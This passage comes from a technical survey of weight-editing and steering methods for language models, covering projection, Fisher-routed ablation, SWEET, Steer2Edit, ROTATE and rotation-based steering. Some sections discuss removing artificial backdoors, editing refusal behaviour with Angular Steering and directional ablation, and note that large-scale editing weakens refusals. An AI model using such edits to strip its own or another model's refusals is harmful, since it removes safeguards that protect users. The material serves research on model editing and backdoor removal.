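NEEDLE also requires someone to find the trigger first. The tests used artificial backdoors with fixed triggers and mostly fixed response wording, none of them designed to resist this kind of edit. The preprint does not establish whether further training could restore a backdoor.

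### Protecting inputs in factual editing

NEEDLE restricts the directions in which an edit can change an MLP's output. Methods for correcting facts in a model often restrict the inputs to which the edit responds. These methods treat the MLP's output matrix W as a memory, where the neuron activations k at the name of a person or thing are the key and the output Wk supplies the stored fact. Adding a matrix Δ to W changes the fact for one key but can also change the outputs for other keys.

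*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a constraint to prevent this. It collects the keys of facts to preserve and computes P, the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. It then adds only ΔP to the weights. Since Pk₀ = 0 for every preserved key k₀,

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

Overlap has the same drawback here as on the output side. If the preserved key is (1, 0) and the key to edit is (0.8, 0.6), the edit can use only the 0.6 in the second coordinate. The weight change must then be about 1.67 times (1/0.6) as large as it would be without the constraint.

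The guarantee covers only the keys used to compute P. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) edited 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and obtained scores close to the original ones. The edits succeeded 99.3% of the time, but the score on neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance began to degrade after about 5,000, and large-scale editing also weakened refusals. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models. Suresh and Hariharan also point out that the method protects the wrong directions if it takes the key from the wrong token.

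In *AlphaEdit*'s formula, the key of the edited fact can still contain features that many names share. For example, the key for "Chrome" partly represents that it is a proper noun, so an edit that responds to this feature will affect other names. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes these shared features from the key before computing the edit. It applies SVD to the keys of 10,000 names and projects out the leading directions, which account for 40% or 60% of the total squared length, depending on the model. It also restricts the change in the output to two directions, one mainly to raise the new answer's score and one mainly to lower the old answer's.

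After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, SUIT preserved 74.2% of neighbouring facts and AlphaEdit preserved 31.0%, although over 97% of the edits succeeded with both methods. AlphaEdit scores lower here than in the reproduction partly because Park and colleagues test only facts that the model could already produce. On prompts about neighbouring facts, 81% of the squared length of AlphaEdit's change came through the shared features, compared with 2% for SUIT. Removing more of the shared features preserved more facts, but beyond a certain point it made the edits less successful.

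Protection on the input side suits a change that should apply to a few recognisable inputs, such as, perhaps, a backdoor with a known trigger. It suits toxicity less well because many kinds of prompt can lead to toxic output, so there is no small set of keys to edit.

### Choosing where to write the correction

NEEDLE can protect only behaviours whose directions the researcher has estimated. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer form of protection, called Fisher-routed ablation, that does not require these estimates. The researchers applied it to open-weight Qwen models to change how the models answer questions on politically contested topics.

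Their edit can be written as

W′ = W − c(bᵀW), with bᵀc = λ

where λ is the fraction of the output along b to remove. Every c that satisfies the constraint removes the same amount along b, so the remaining freedom in c can serve to limit side effects. Plain projection uses c = λb. Fisher-routed ablation puts more of the correction on coordinates that have little influence on the model's predictions.

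It measures this influence with the diagonal Fisher information Fᵢ. For coordinate i of the component's output, Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a token sampled from the model's own predictions. Chen and colleagues estimated it on prompts covering safety, tool use, instruction following, several languages and general ability. Minimising the sum of Fᵢcᵢ², with a small addition to every Fᵢ, gives

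cᵢ proportional to bᵢ / (Fᵢ + 0.05F̄)

where F̄ is the average of the Fᵢ. The added term stops coordinates with almost no measured influence from receiving enormous corrections.

In the earlier example, suppose the denominators for the two coordinates are 9 and 1. With λ = 1, c is (0.21, 1.39) and the output (1, 1) becomes (0.71, −0.95). The new output has no component along b, and its component along r is 0.71, compared with −0.12 after plain projection and 1 after the constrained edit. As the first denominator grows, the result approaches that of the constrained edit.

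Chen and colleagues compared their method with plain directional ablation by running 201 trials of each, varying the direction, location and strength of the edit. At the same rate of unwanted answers, plain ablation caused 2.0 to 5.0 times as much KL divergence. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of Fisher routing, because the two searches also had different objectives. The search for the new method minimised KL divergence over several tokens and a broad set of prompts, while the baseline search minimised it for a single token on fewer prompts. The researchers recalculated the baseline's scores on the broader measure only afterwards.

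They then trained the selected models with DPO. The final models refused 0.8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the originals and scored within a point of them on general ability. These results reflect the combined effect of the ablation and the training.

Diagonal Fisher information treats each coordinate separately, so it can miss a useful direction spread across many coordinates that each have little influence. Even so, Fisher weights seem to carry useful information. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses them to protect existing knowledge during factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper tests equal and random weights in their place and attributes the method's gains to the information in the Fisher weights. Estimating the Fisher weights from only 50 examples kept most of the benefit.

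## Editing the output directions of selected neurons and heads

NEEDLE projects its direction out of every component that writes to the stream within a range of layers. Other methods select individual neurons and heads, as ablation does, but change only what those components write along one direction.

### Directional attribution

SWEET, a method for making models less easily distracted, selects components by the dot product dᵀc introduced earlier, a score called directional attribution. Fu and colleagues average it over the tokens of each response and then over responses. For a neuron with output vector w, the average score is

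Ā = ā · (dᵀw)

where ā is the neuron's average activation. The table adds invented activations to the three neurons from the earlier example.

| | Output along d per unit of activation | Average activation | Attribution | Share of squared length along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Neuron B | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Neuron C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11% |

Neuron C contributes most because it is so active, although little of its output vector lies along d. Zeroing the neuron would also delete the part of the vector orthogonal to d, which makes up 89% of its squared length and which projection keeps. Attribution is therefore a better guide to which components to project than to which to zero, because it measures only how much a component writes along d.

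A component with a positive average can still write against d on some tokens, and the edit removes those contributions too. Raw scores are also hard to compare across layers, because the typical size of a component's output varies with depth. Fu and colleagues still rank neurons from all layers together and do the same for heads.

### How SWEET finds its two directions

The method starts with maths problems with an irrelevant detail added. For example, a question about the total price of some pens might also mention that the blue ones are slightly shorter. For each model, Fu and colleagues took 20 problems that the model solved without the detail but failed with it. They then estimated two directions per layer.

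To compute the token-level direction, the researchers feed the model one of its own responses twice, once after the original problem and once after the distracting version. At each position they measure the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions, and they keep the smallest set of positions that accounts for half the total divergence. They then average the difference in activations over those positions, where the distractor affects the predictions most. They do this with the response to each version of the problem and average the results.

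The sequence-level direction is computed by averaging the activations over every token of each of the two responses that the model wrote independently, then comparing the averages. It can capture broader habits, such as repeated self-doubt, but also any other difference between a correct response and a wrong one.

Both estimates divide each coordinate's mean difference by a measure of how much that difference varies between pairs:

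vᵢ = mᵢ / (sᵢ + 0.25 · median of s)

Here mᵢ is the mean difference in coordinate i and sᵢ is its standard deviation. If two coordinates both have a mean difference of 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, they receive values of 1.33 and 0.57. The formula favours consistent differences, but the resulting vector depends on the choice of coordinate axes and generally doesn't point along the mean difference, so projecting it out leaves part of that difference in place. SWEET therefore weakens the behaviour, but by the theorem behind LEACE a linear classifier could still detect the distractor.

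Twenty pairs gave fairly stable directions. Their average cosine similarity with directions from separate pairs ranged across models from 0.86 to 0.96 for the sequence-level direction and from 0.81 to 0.91 for the token-level direction.

### How many components SWEET edits

SWEET projects the token-level direction out of MLP neurons and the sequence-level direction out of attention heads, because an MLP works on each token separately while attention gathers information across the text. The researchers chose the number of components using 100 problems, each with and without a distractor, which they excluded from the final tests. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate each setting was than each model's best setting, averaged over five models.

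| Share of positively attributed components edited | Neurons | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The final edit covered the top 25% of positively attributed neurons and all positively attributed heads. In Qwen3-4B, that meant 824 heads, about 70% of the total. The edit is much more selective in the direition it removes than in its choice of heads. Small edits did worse, which suggests that many components help produce the behaviour.

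Using one setting for every model also had a drawback. Qwen3-4B averaged 91% on the calibration problems with 5% of its positively attributed heads edited and 86% with all of them edited.

### Results on reasoning models

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems. On average, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on problems with distractors and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the original problems. The relative gap, the difference between the two accuracies divided by the original accuracy, fell from 17.6% to 2.5%.

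Some losses don't show in the averages. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on original problems fell from 76.7% to 74.0%, mostly because its accuracy on 90 problems from AIME, a difficult competition, fell from 54.4% to 40.0%. A model can also narrow the gap by doing worse on the original problems, so interpreting a smaller gap requires both accuracies.

Adding more edits did not reliably improve accuracy. When the researchers projected both directions out of both neurons and heads, average accuracy fell to 63.1% with distractors and 63.6% without. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell the most, from 52.0% to 39.2% on problems with distractors, while the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those problems rose.

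### Steer2Edit's rank-one update

Full projection treats every selected component alike. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead give each component its own strength, and they strengthen helpful components as well as weakening harmful ones. They start from a steering vector v, the mean difference between a block's outputs on responses with and without a desired behaviour. Researchers normally add such a vector to the stream while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. Steer2Edit uses it to change each component's output matrix W by

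ΔW = λukᵀ

The three parts have separate roles:

1. The output direction u determines where the change appears. Sun and colleagues require the edit to change nothing perpendicular to v, so u must be v scaled to length 1, written d below.
2. The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the change. For internal activations z, the component already writes dᵀWz along d, and the edit adds λkᵀz. The two are perfectly correlated if k points along Wᵀd, so the change is largest where the component already writes most along d.
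3. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output at its average input.

The formula for the strength is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. The edit does not change any component with |g| below ρα. Unlike raw attribution, the cosine makes components in different layers comparable.

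Substituting u and k gives

W′ = (I + (λ / |Wᵀd|) ddᵀ)W

This is the partial projection described earlier, with a strength that varies between components and can have either sign. Full projection corresponds to λ = −|Wᵀd|. The next table shows both methods applied to three neurons with positive average activations. Toxicity lies along the first axis, so Steer2Edit's vector v points the opposite way. The settings are ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The last column assumes that SWEET selects every neuron with a positive attribution.

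| Original output vector | λ | After Steer2Edit | After SWEET's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | −1.22 | (1.78, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0) | −1.22 | (−0.92, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4, 0) |
| (−3, 4, 0) | +1.22 | (−4.22, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) |

The first two neurons point the same way, so they receive the same λ. The change roughly halves the larger neuron's toxic output but reverses the smaller one's. The third neuron already wrote against toxicity, and Steer2Edit strengthens that effect. Steer2Edit therefore redistributes a behaviour among components and does not guarantee that any of them stops writing along d.

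### Steer2Edit's trade-offs

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation-steering methods on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested refusals of harmful requests under attack, preference for true answers over plausible false ones, and reasoning length. At matched performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. One steering method came close on safety in Mistral-7B but did much worse on the other two aims.

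In these comparisons, editing selected components works better than adding one vector to the whole residual stream. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing which components to edit and how much from giving each edit its own strength.

The best edits for safety and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads. Shortening the reasoning required changing MLP neurons across many layers, and two of the steering methods, which act at a single layer, barely shortened it. SWEET also worked best when it edited a large share of the neurons. Habits of reasoning may therefore be hard to change by editing a few components.

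### The same direction, applied in different ways

Fu and colleagues adapted Steer2Edit, activation steering and ThinkEdit to the distractor problems. ThinkEdit is an earlier method from the Steer2Edit group that edits attention heads to stop reasoning models from thinking too briefly. They used SWEET's sequence-level direction for all three methods and kept each method's setting the same across models. The table averages the published results over the five models.

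| Method | Direction | Accuracy with distractors | Accuracy on originals | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 53.7% | 65.2% | 17.6% |
| Activation steering | Sequence-level | 60.2% | 68.4% | 11.9% |
| ThinkEdit | Sequence-level | 57.9% | 66.0% | 12.3% |
| Steer2Edit | Sequence-level | 60.1% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| SWEET, heads only | Sequence-level | 61.1% | 67.9% | 10.0% |
| SWEET, neurons only | Token-level | 63.5% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
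| SWEET, both | Both | 65.5% | 67.2% | 2.5% |

Activation steering, Steer2Edit and SWEET's head edit all reached 60% to 61% on problems with distractors when they used the same direction. Most of SWEET's lead therefore seems to come from the token-level direction, which the other methods did not use, and little from its way of editing the weights. Activation steering had the highest accuracy on the original problems.

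Results again varied between models, which the averages don't show. Steer2Edit came close to SWEET on the smallest model but reduced both accuracies on the 7-billion-parameter one. It was also sensitive to its settings. When it edited both heads and neurons with α at 0.1, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced average accuracy on the calibration problems from 83.7% to 60.8%.

ThinkEdit ranks all heads without filtering by the sign of their attribution, so its ranking includes heads that write against the direction. In its calibration, editing 5% of the heads raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.5%, but editing all of them lowered it to 64.7%. SWEET could edit all of its positively attributed heads without a similar drop. This fits the earlier warning about deleting negative contributions, although the two methods may differ in other ways that matter.

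### What SWEET changes in the reasoning

The two directions appear to affect different behaviours. The token-level direction most strongly promoted words such as "also", "given" and "additionally", which often introduce another condition. Without an edit, 63.9% of responses repeated wording from the distractor. The neuron edit reduced this to 14.4%, while the head edit barely changed it, at 63.5%.

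Fu and colleagues also used a language model to judge which of two responses devoted less of its reasoning to the distractor. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a result only if the two verdicts agreed. The judge picked the neuron-edited model's response in 51.6% of pairs and the original model's in 4.4%. Two other judges also favoured the edited model, but by smaller margins, 34.2% to 10.2% and 41.6% to 21.0%.

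The head edit mainly reduced overthinking, in which the model revisits steps that were already sound. On the original problems, the head edit increased correct answers per token by 10.4%, while the neuron edit barely changed that figure.

Shorter reasoning could explain much of the improvement. When Fu and colleagues stopped the unedited models after 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made them answer, accuracy on problems with distractors rose to 62.4%, about three quarters of SWEET's gain, and accuracy on the originals stayed at 65.3%. SWEET still did better while shortening the responses less, and the drop in repeated wording suggests it also changed how the models treated the distractor.

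The experiments do not show whether projection is better than ablation, because none of SWEET's variants zeroes the same neurons and heads to test whether preserving the rest of their output matters. The experiments also lack a control that projects random directions out of the same components. The tests cover only irrelevant details in maths problems, so the edit's effect on other kinds of distraction is unknown.

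### Editing whole layers or input weights

DAMA, from *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023), selects whole MLP layers and projects a subspace associated with gender bias out of their outputs. This avoids having to score thousands of neurons, but every neuron in those layers loses its output in that subspace, including any neurons that counteract the bias. SWEET guards against this by editing only components with positive attribution.

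*Model Surgery*, the probe-based method mentioned earlier, shifts selected rows of the MLP's gate matrix along the direction of its probe. If g is one of these rows, h is what the MLP reads from the stream, p is the probe direction and β is the size of the shift, the input to the neuron's gate changes from g·h to

g·h + β(p·h)

The edit changes the neuron's response only when p·h is nonzero. However, changing the neuron's activation scales its entire output vector, so the edit strengthens or weakens all of the neuron's functions together on the inputs it affects. Projection on the output side instead removes one direction on every input and preserves the others.

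### Splitting one neuron into channels

Avrahamy and colleagues use a method called ROTATE to split a neuron's weight vector into several directions. It needs only the weights, whereas all the methods above need examples of the behaviour to estimate a direction. ROTATE multiplies a candidate direction v by the matrix that produces the final token scores, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. It then looks for directions that strongly affect the scores of a few tokens and barely affect the rest.

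It measures this by kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the average. For scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

K(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

The search minimises

−λ log(1 + K(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where λ is a fixed weight. The first term favours a concentrated set of tokens, and the cosine keeps v close to the neuron's real weight vector w. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the search hides the tokens most responsible for it and starts again. They extracted 50 channels from each vector. Four runs from different random starting points recovered similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

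The output channels of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B include one for the words "negative" and "positive", one for punctuation that closes blocks of code, one for contractions such as "wasn't" and one for words meaning "until". Editing the neuron by removing one channel could leave most of these functions in place, whereas zeroing it would remove them all.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the input side, they took texts that strongly activated a neuron and matched each text with the channel that aligned best with the stream. Removing that channel from the gate weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on those texts, while removing a different channel left the activation close to its original value.

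On the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector represents, and counted how often the answers contained the 50 tokens that a channel promotes most. Removing that channel made these tokens 87% to 90% less frequent on average. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent, perhaps because the remaining channels had less competition.

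The standard deviation of that increase was 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel could affect another far more than average. Channels of the same neuron were also not perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.22 between two channels in the setting that best balanced separation and coverage. The output test decoded the weight vector in isolation, so it does not show how the model's ordinary writing would change.

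ROTATE can find only directions that correspond to particular tokens, so it misses other neuron functions, such as tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence. The method seems better suited to removing offensive vocabulary than to removing a broad disposition that many different words can express.

ROTATE uses rotations only to search for interpretable directions, not to edit behaviour. Each one is technically a single reflection, which preserves length as a rotation does.

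## Rotating output directions instead of deleting them

Rotation is meant to turn a component's output vector away from the unwanted direction d without shortening it. Researchers use the word for three operations, only one of which reliably stops a component from writing along d.

### Three meanings of rotation

A fixed rotation needs a second unit vector e, perpendicular to d, and an angle θ. It turns everything in the plane of d and e by θ and leaves all other directions alone:

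R = I + (cos θ − 1)(ddᵀ + eeᵀ) + sin θ(edᵀ − deᵀ)

Applying R to d gives cos θ · d + sin θ · e, and applying it to e gives cos θ · e − sin θ · d. At 90°, d becomes e, but e becomes −d. A component's original output along e therefore ends up along d with its sign reversed.

The reflection I − 2ddᵀ reverses the component along d and leaves everything else unchanged. It is the partial projection described earlier, with a strength of 2.

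Rescaled projection removes the output vector's component along d and then stretches the remainder to the original length. If φ is the angle between the output vector and d, the stretch factor is 1/sin φ. Each vector turns just far enough to become perpendicular to d, so the angle of rotation depends on φ.

The table applies all three to the neurons from the earlier example, with d as the first axis and e as the third.

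| Neuron | Original | Fixed 90° rotation | Reflection | Rescaled projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | (−3, 4, 0) | (0, 5, 0) |
| B | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | (−5, 0, 0) | undefined |
| C | (1, 2, 2) | (−2, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 2) | (0, 2.12, 2.12) |

The fixed rotation works for A and B because neither wrote anything along e. Neuron C did, so its output along d is now twice as large as before and points the opposite way. The reflection makes all three neurons write against toxicity, but it would also make a neuron that counteracts toxicity promote it.

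The fixed rotation and the reflection both preserve information because they are invertible. Applying the same R to every output changes the direction of the difference between two class means but not its length, so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier could still detect the concept. The behaviour may stop anyway, because the later layers' weights are unchanged and still respond to it along d. But those layers may already use e for something else, and further training could make them respond to the behaviour along e.

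Rescaled projection removes the output along d, but it can't restore the length of a neuron like B, because projection leaves nothing to stretch. In practice, rounding errors may leave a tiny remainder, and stretching it would produce a full-length vector in an arbitrary direction, so the software has to set such remainders to zero. The problem is milder for other neurons closely aligned with d. When cos φ is 0.99, rescaling makes the remainder 7.1 times as long. For a typical neuron in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, rescaling stretches the remainder by only about 0.01%, so rescaled and plain projection are almost the same edit.

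### Rescaling columns and rescaling rows

Restoring the columns of an output matrix W, the neurons' output vectors, to their original lengths multiplies the projected matrix on the right by a diagonal matrix S of stretch factors:

W′ = (I − ddᵀ)WS

The edited neurons still write nothing along d, because dᵀ(I − ddᵀ) = 0. Restoring the lengths of the rows instead puts S on the left, where it multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a different number, as the unequal gains of a normalisation step do. This can bring back the output along d. The next example has two neurons and d = (0.6, 0.8).

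| Matrix | Neuron 1 | Part along d | Neuron 2 | Part along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | 3 | (0, 5) | 4 |
| Projected | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (−2.4, 1.8) | 0 |
| Projected, columns rescaled | (4, −3) | 0 | (−4, 3) | 0 |
| Projected, rows rescaled | (4, −4) | −0.8 | (−3, 3) | 0.6 |

This mistake is easy to make because some software stores W and some stores its transpose. Computing dᵀW′ after the edit would reveal it.

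Column rescaling preserves the length of each neuron's output vector but not the length of the layer's output, and it disturbs the balance between neurons whose outputs partly cancel. If both neurons in the example have an activation of 1, their original outputs add up to (5, 5). Plain projection reduces that sum to (0.8, −0.6), while column rescaling makes the two outputs cancel completely. The same problem affects an attention head, which mixes its columns in proportions that depend on the input.

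Multiplying the whole projected matrix by one number avoids this because it keeps the proportions between neurons' outputs, but it also lengthens outputs that had no component along d.

### Why length might matter

RMSNorm rescales the stream before each component reads it, and this affects the whole stream and a single output vector differently.

If projection turns a stream of (6, 8) into (0, 8), the second coordinate goes from 0.8 of the stream's length to all of it, so after normalisation it is 25% larger in the next component's input. Stretching the stream back to a length of 10 would not change that input, because normalisation rescales the stream anyway. But it would reduce the effect of later outputs, since an output of length 2 changes the direction of a stream of length 10 less than that of a stream of length 8.

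If projection shortens a neuron's output, normalising the residual stream does not restore that neuron's share of it, and every other contribution counts for slightly more. But projection removes only the part of the output along d. If later layers respond to individual directions, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, plain projection gives them the right amount of every direction except d, while rotation gives them too much of some other direction.

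The case for rotation is stronger if a model depends on its activations having their usual length. Most of the evidence about this comes from activation steering.

### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, measured activation lengths in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that within each layer they were roughly the same for desirable and undesirable answers. They argued that adding a steering vector either breaks this pattern or does too little. With a small vector, an earlier steering method changed whether Llama 2 answered correctly on only 8.6% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A much larger vector changed 34.2%, but more of those answers became wrong than became right.

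Their alternative edits the five layers where a linear probe p best separates truthful from untruthful answers. If the probe classifies an activation a as untruthful, the method reflects it:

ȧ = (I − 2ppᵀ/pᵀp)a

A small neural network then predicts the angle γ₁ by which a should turn. The final activation lies in the plane of a and its reflection:

â = (sin γ₁ / sin γ₂) ȧ + (sin(γ₂ − γ₁) / sin γ₂) a

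where γ₂ is the angle between a and ȧ. All three vectors have the same length. The reflection is a cheap way to find the plane, since computing a separate high-dimensional rotation matrix for every activation would be expensive.

The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option. "Learned addition" is a comparison method in which a network predicts a vector to add to each activation.

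| Model | Original | Learned addition | Reflection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.6% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 29.3% | 35.9% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 55.0% |

Reflection alone had no measurable effect, given standard errors of about 2.5 points, and neither did the full method on Mistral. The gains on the two Llama models depended on the predicted angle. The learned addition also adapted to each activation but did much worse. This is some evidence that rotating works better than adding, though the two networks had different things to learn. The full method left Llama 2's perplexity on ordinary text at 13.7. On ToxiGen, a multiple-choice test of toxicity, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.5 points on the Llama models and by 6.6 on Mistral.

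Fixed weights cannot reproduce this method, because the probe's classification and the predicted angle both depend on the activation. Even the version without angle prediction cannot be written as a matrix, because it reverses the component along p only when that component is negative, which amounts to taking its absolute value.

### Angular Steering

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue for rotation because RMSNorm discards the residual stream's length before every attention and MLP block, from which they concluded that its direction carries the content. Their method rotates activations within a single plane, which is the same for the whole model. One axis is the behaviour's direction d, and the other, e, captures how estimates of d vary between layers. They tested the method mainly on refusals, and also on emotions.

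One version turns every activation by the same angle, using the matrix R. The version they used in practice turns each activation h to a chosen target angle θ:

h′ = h − h_P + |h_P|(cos θ · d + sin θ · e)

Here h_P is the part of h that lies in the plane. With a target of 90°, activations with in-plane coordinates (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (0, 5). The edit removes the part along d, but the size of that part still affects the length along e. An adaptive variant rotates only the activations that point towards d.

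Vu and Nguyen also claim that adding a steering vector and projecting out a direction are special cases of rotation. Let h_⊥ be the part of h perpendicular to d. Adding αd to h and restoring the original length turns h, within the plane of h and d, to an angle from d whose tangent is

|h_⊥| / (h·d + α)

Projecting a direction d out of an activation h and then restoring h's original length rotates h to 90° from d. Without the rescaling, the projection is not a pure rotation. The rotation takes place in the plane containing h and d, so the plane differs for every activation, whereas Angular Steering uses a fixed plane.

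Projection with rescaling turns each activation individually, but it is not a rotation of the space. For example, if d is the first axis, it sends (3, 4, 0) to (0, 5, 0) and (3, 0, 4) to (0, 0, 5). The dot product of the two vectors changes from 9 to 0, whereas a rotation would have preserved it.

The side effects of steering depended heavily on the choice of plane. Vu and Nguyen steered six models to angles all around the circle and measured the unedited model's perplexity on the resulting text. For Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity peaked at 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane of h and d. The fixed plane had the lower peak in all six models. This may be because turning h all the way to d within the plane of h and d replaces the entire activation with a multiple of d, whereas rotating in the fixed plane changes only two dimensions.

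With the angle set to about 90° in the plane of h and d, the edited models did nearly as well on general tests as the unedited ones. This setting is rescaled projection, which therefore seems to be one of the safer ways to use this plane. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on the target behaviour in five of the six models.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) prove that the matrix R preserves length. R rotates the part of h inside the plane without changing its length and leaves the rest of h unchanged, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total length stays the same. They also claim that the target-angle formula does not preserve length, and blame this for incoherent text. Their proof shows only that the formula can change a vector when the target is 0°. For example, it turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), but both have length 5. The Pythagorean argument also applies to this formula,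 so if the software follows the formula, a change in length cannot explain the incoherence.

### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the assumption behind these methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained linear probes on the original activations, on the same activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling to length 1 barely affected accuracy, and probes trained on the lengths alone stayed near chance, so the information about these concepts lay mainly in the direction of the activations.

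Lengths were less uniform than Pham and Nguyen's results from three models had suggested. They were fairly consistent in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied widely in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation steps cause this variation.

They then compared ways of steering towards a concept at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. If s is the concept's direction, r the length of the stream and v the unit vector along the rest of it, spherical steering sets the cosine with s to a chosen value γ and keeps the length:

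h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Matched addition adds just enough of s to reach the same cosine as spherical steering and lets the length change. The two methods produce vectors that point in the same direction, so any difference in their effects comes from length. At high γ, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition and often reduced the model's general knowledge more.

To test the effect of length directly, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the output of spherical steering by a number β. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The largest value they tried was 1.2, so the best setting may be higher.

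They suggest that a strongly steered stream of fixed length has too little room for other information. The formula supports this in the simple case where the stream starts with no component along s. Spherical steering to γ = 0.7 then shrinks everything else to 71% of its original size, setting β to 1.2 brings it back to 86%, and matched addition leaves it at 100%. The edits that shrank the rest of the stream least also did the least damage. This explanation fits less well with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that restoring the original length made little difference after they added the same vector to every activation.

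Removing a concept means setting the target γ to 0. Matched addition then subtracts exactly the part along s, which makes it plain projection, and spherical steering becomes rescaled projection. The experiments covered values of γ from 0.1 to 0.7, so they did not test removal. Plain projection would usually shorten the stream only slightly. For example, a stream whose cosine with s is 0.3 loses 4.6% of its length. The study therefore gives little reason to expect rescaled projection to remove a behaviour better than plain projection does.

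### Which rotations fixed weights can hold

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a researcher can rotate it by any rule and save the result. A researcher can make an edit to the whole residual stream permanent only if the edit applies the same linear map to every activation.

| Edit | Can fixed weights hold it? | Part along d afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | A mixture of the old parts along d and e |
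| Reflection | Yes, if it applies to every input | The old part with its sign reversed |
| Rescaled projection of output vectors | Yes | None |
| Rescaled projection of the stream | No, because the stretch depends on the stream | None |
| Turning the stream to a target angle | No, because the turn depends on the stream | None at 90° or 270° |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | No, because it uses a probe and a network | Depends on the predicted angle |

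A researcher could also rotate each output vector to a target angle and save the rotated vector. But some neurons have negative activations on some inputs, and a neuron that writes against d when its activation is positive writes towards d when its activation is negative. Only a vector perpendicular to d avoids writing towards d for both signs.

Where a rotation acts also matters. The fixed-angle version of Angular Steering applies a rotation R to a component's input h, just after normalisation. Multiplying the component's input weights by R gives exactly the same result, because W_in(Rh) = (W_in R)h.

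Multiplying every writing matrix by R differs from rotating the stream after every addition, because repeated rotations accumulate. In the 30-layer model from the earlier example, a run-time rotation of 10° would turn the embedding 61 times, for a total of 610°, while the weight edit would turn it once, by 10°. Projection avoids this problem because applying the same projection again has no further effect.

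### Tests of permanent rotation

A limited search found no published test of a fixed, permanent rotation of output directions as a way to remove toxicity, a backdoor or any other behaviour. The closest work found is about making a model forget specific material.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, trained Llama 2 7B to give random answers or say "I don't know" on the material to forget. They replaced each edited attention matrix W with (I + BA)W, where B and A are small LoRA matrices. A penalty pushed BA towards being antisymmetric (its transpose equals its negative). If BA is small and antisymmetric, I + BA is close to a rotation.

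The method was tested on questions about invented authors, with three successive requests to forget. After the third, the model's score on the questions it was meant to forget fell from 85.3% to 20.6%, while its score on questions about real authors stayed at 89.0%.

A separate detector estimates how closely each input resembles the material to forget and scales BA accordingly. If the resemblance is low enough, the scale is zero and the model runs unmodified. Because the rotation is not permanent, the unchanged score does not show that it was harmless, and the method's specificity depends heavily on the detector.

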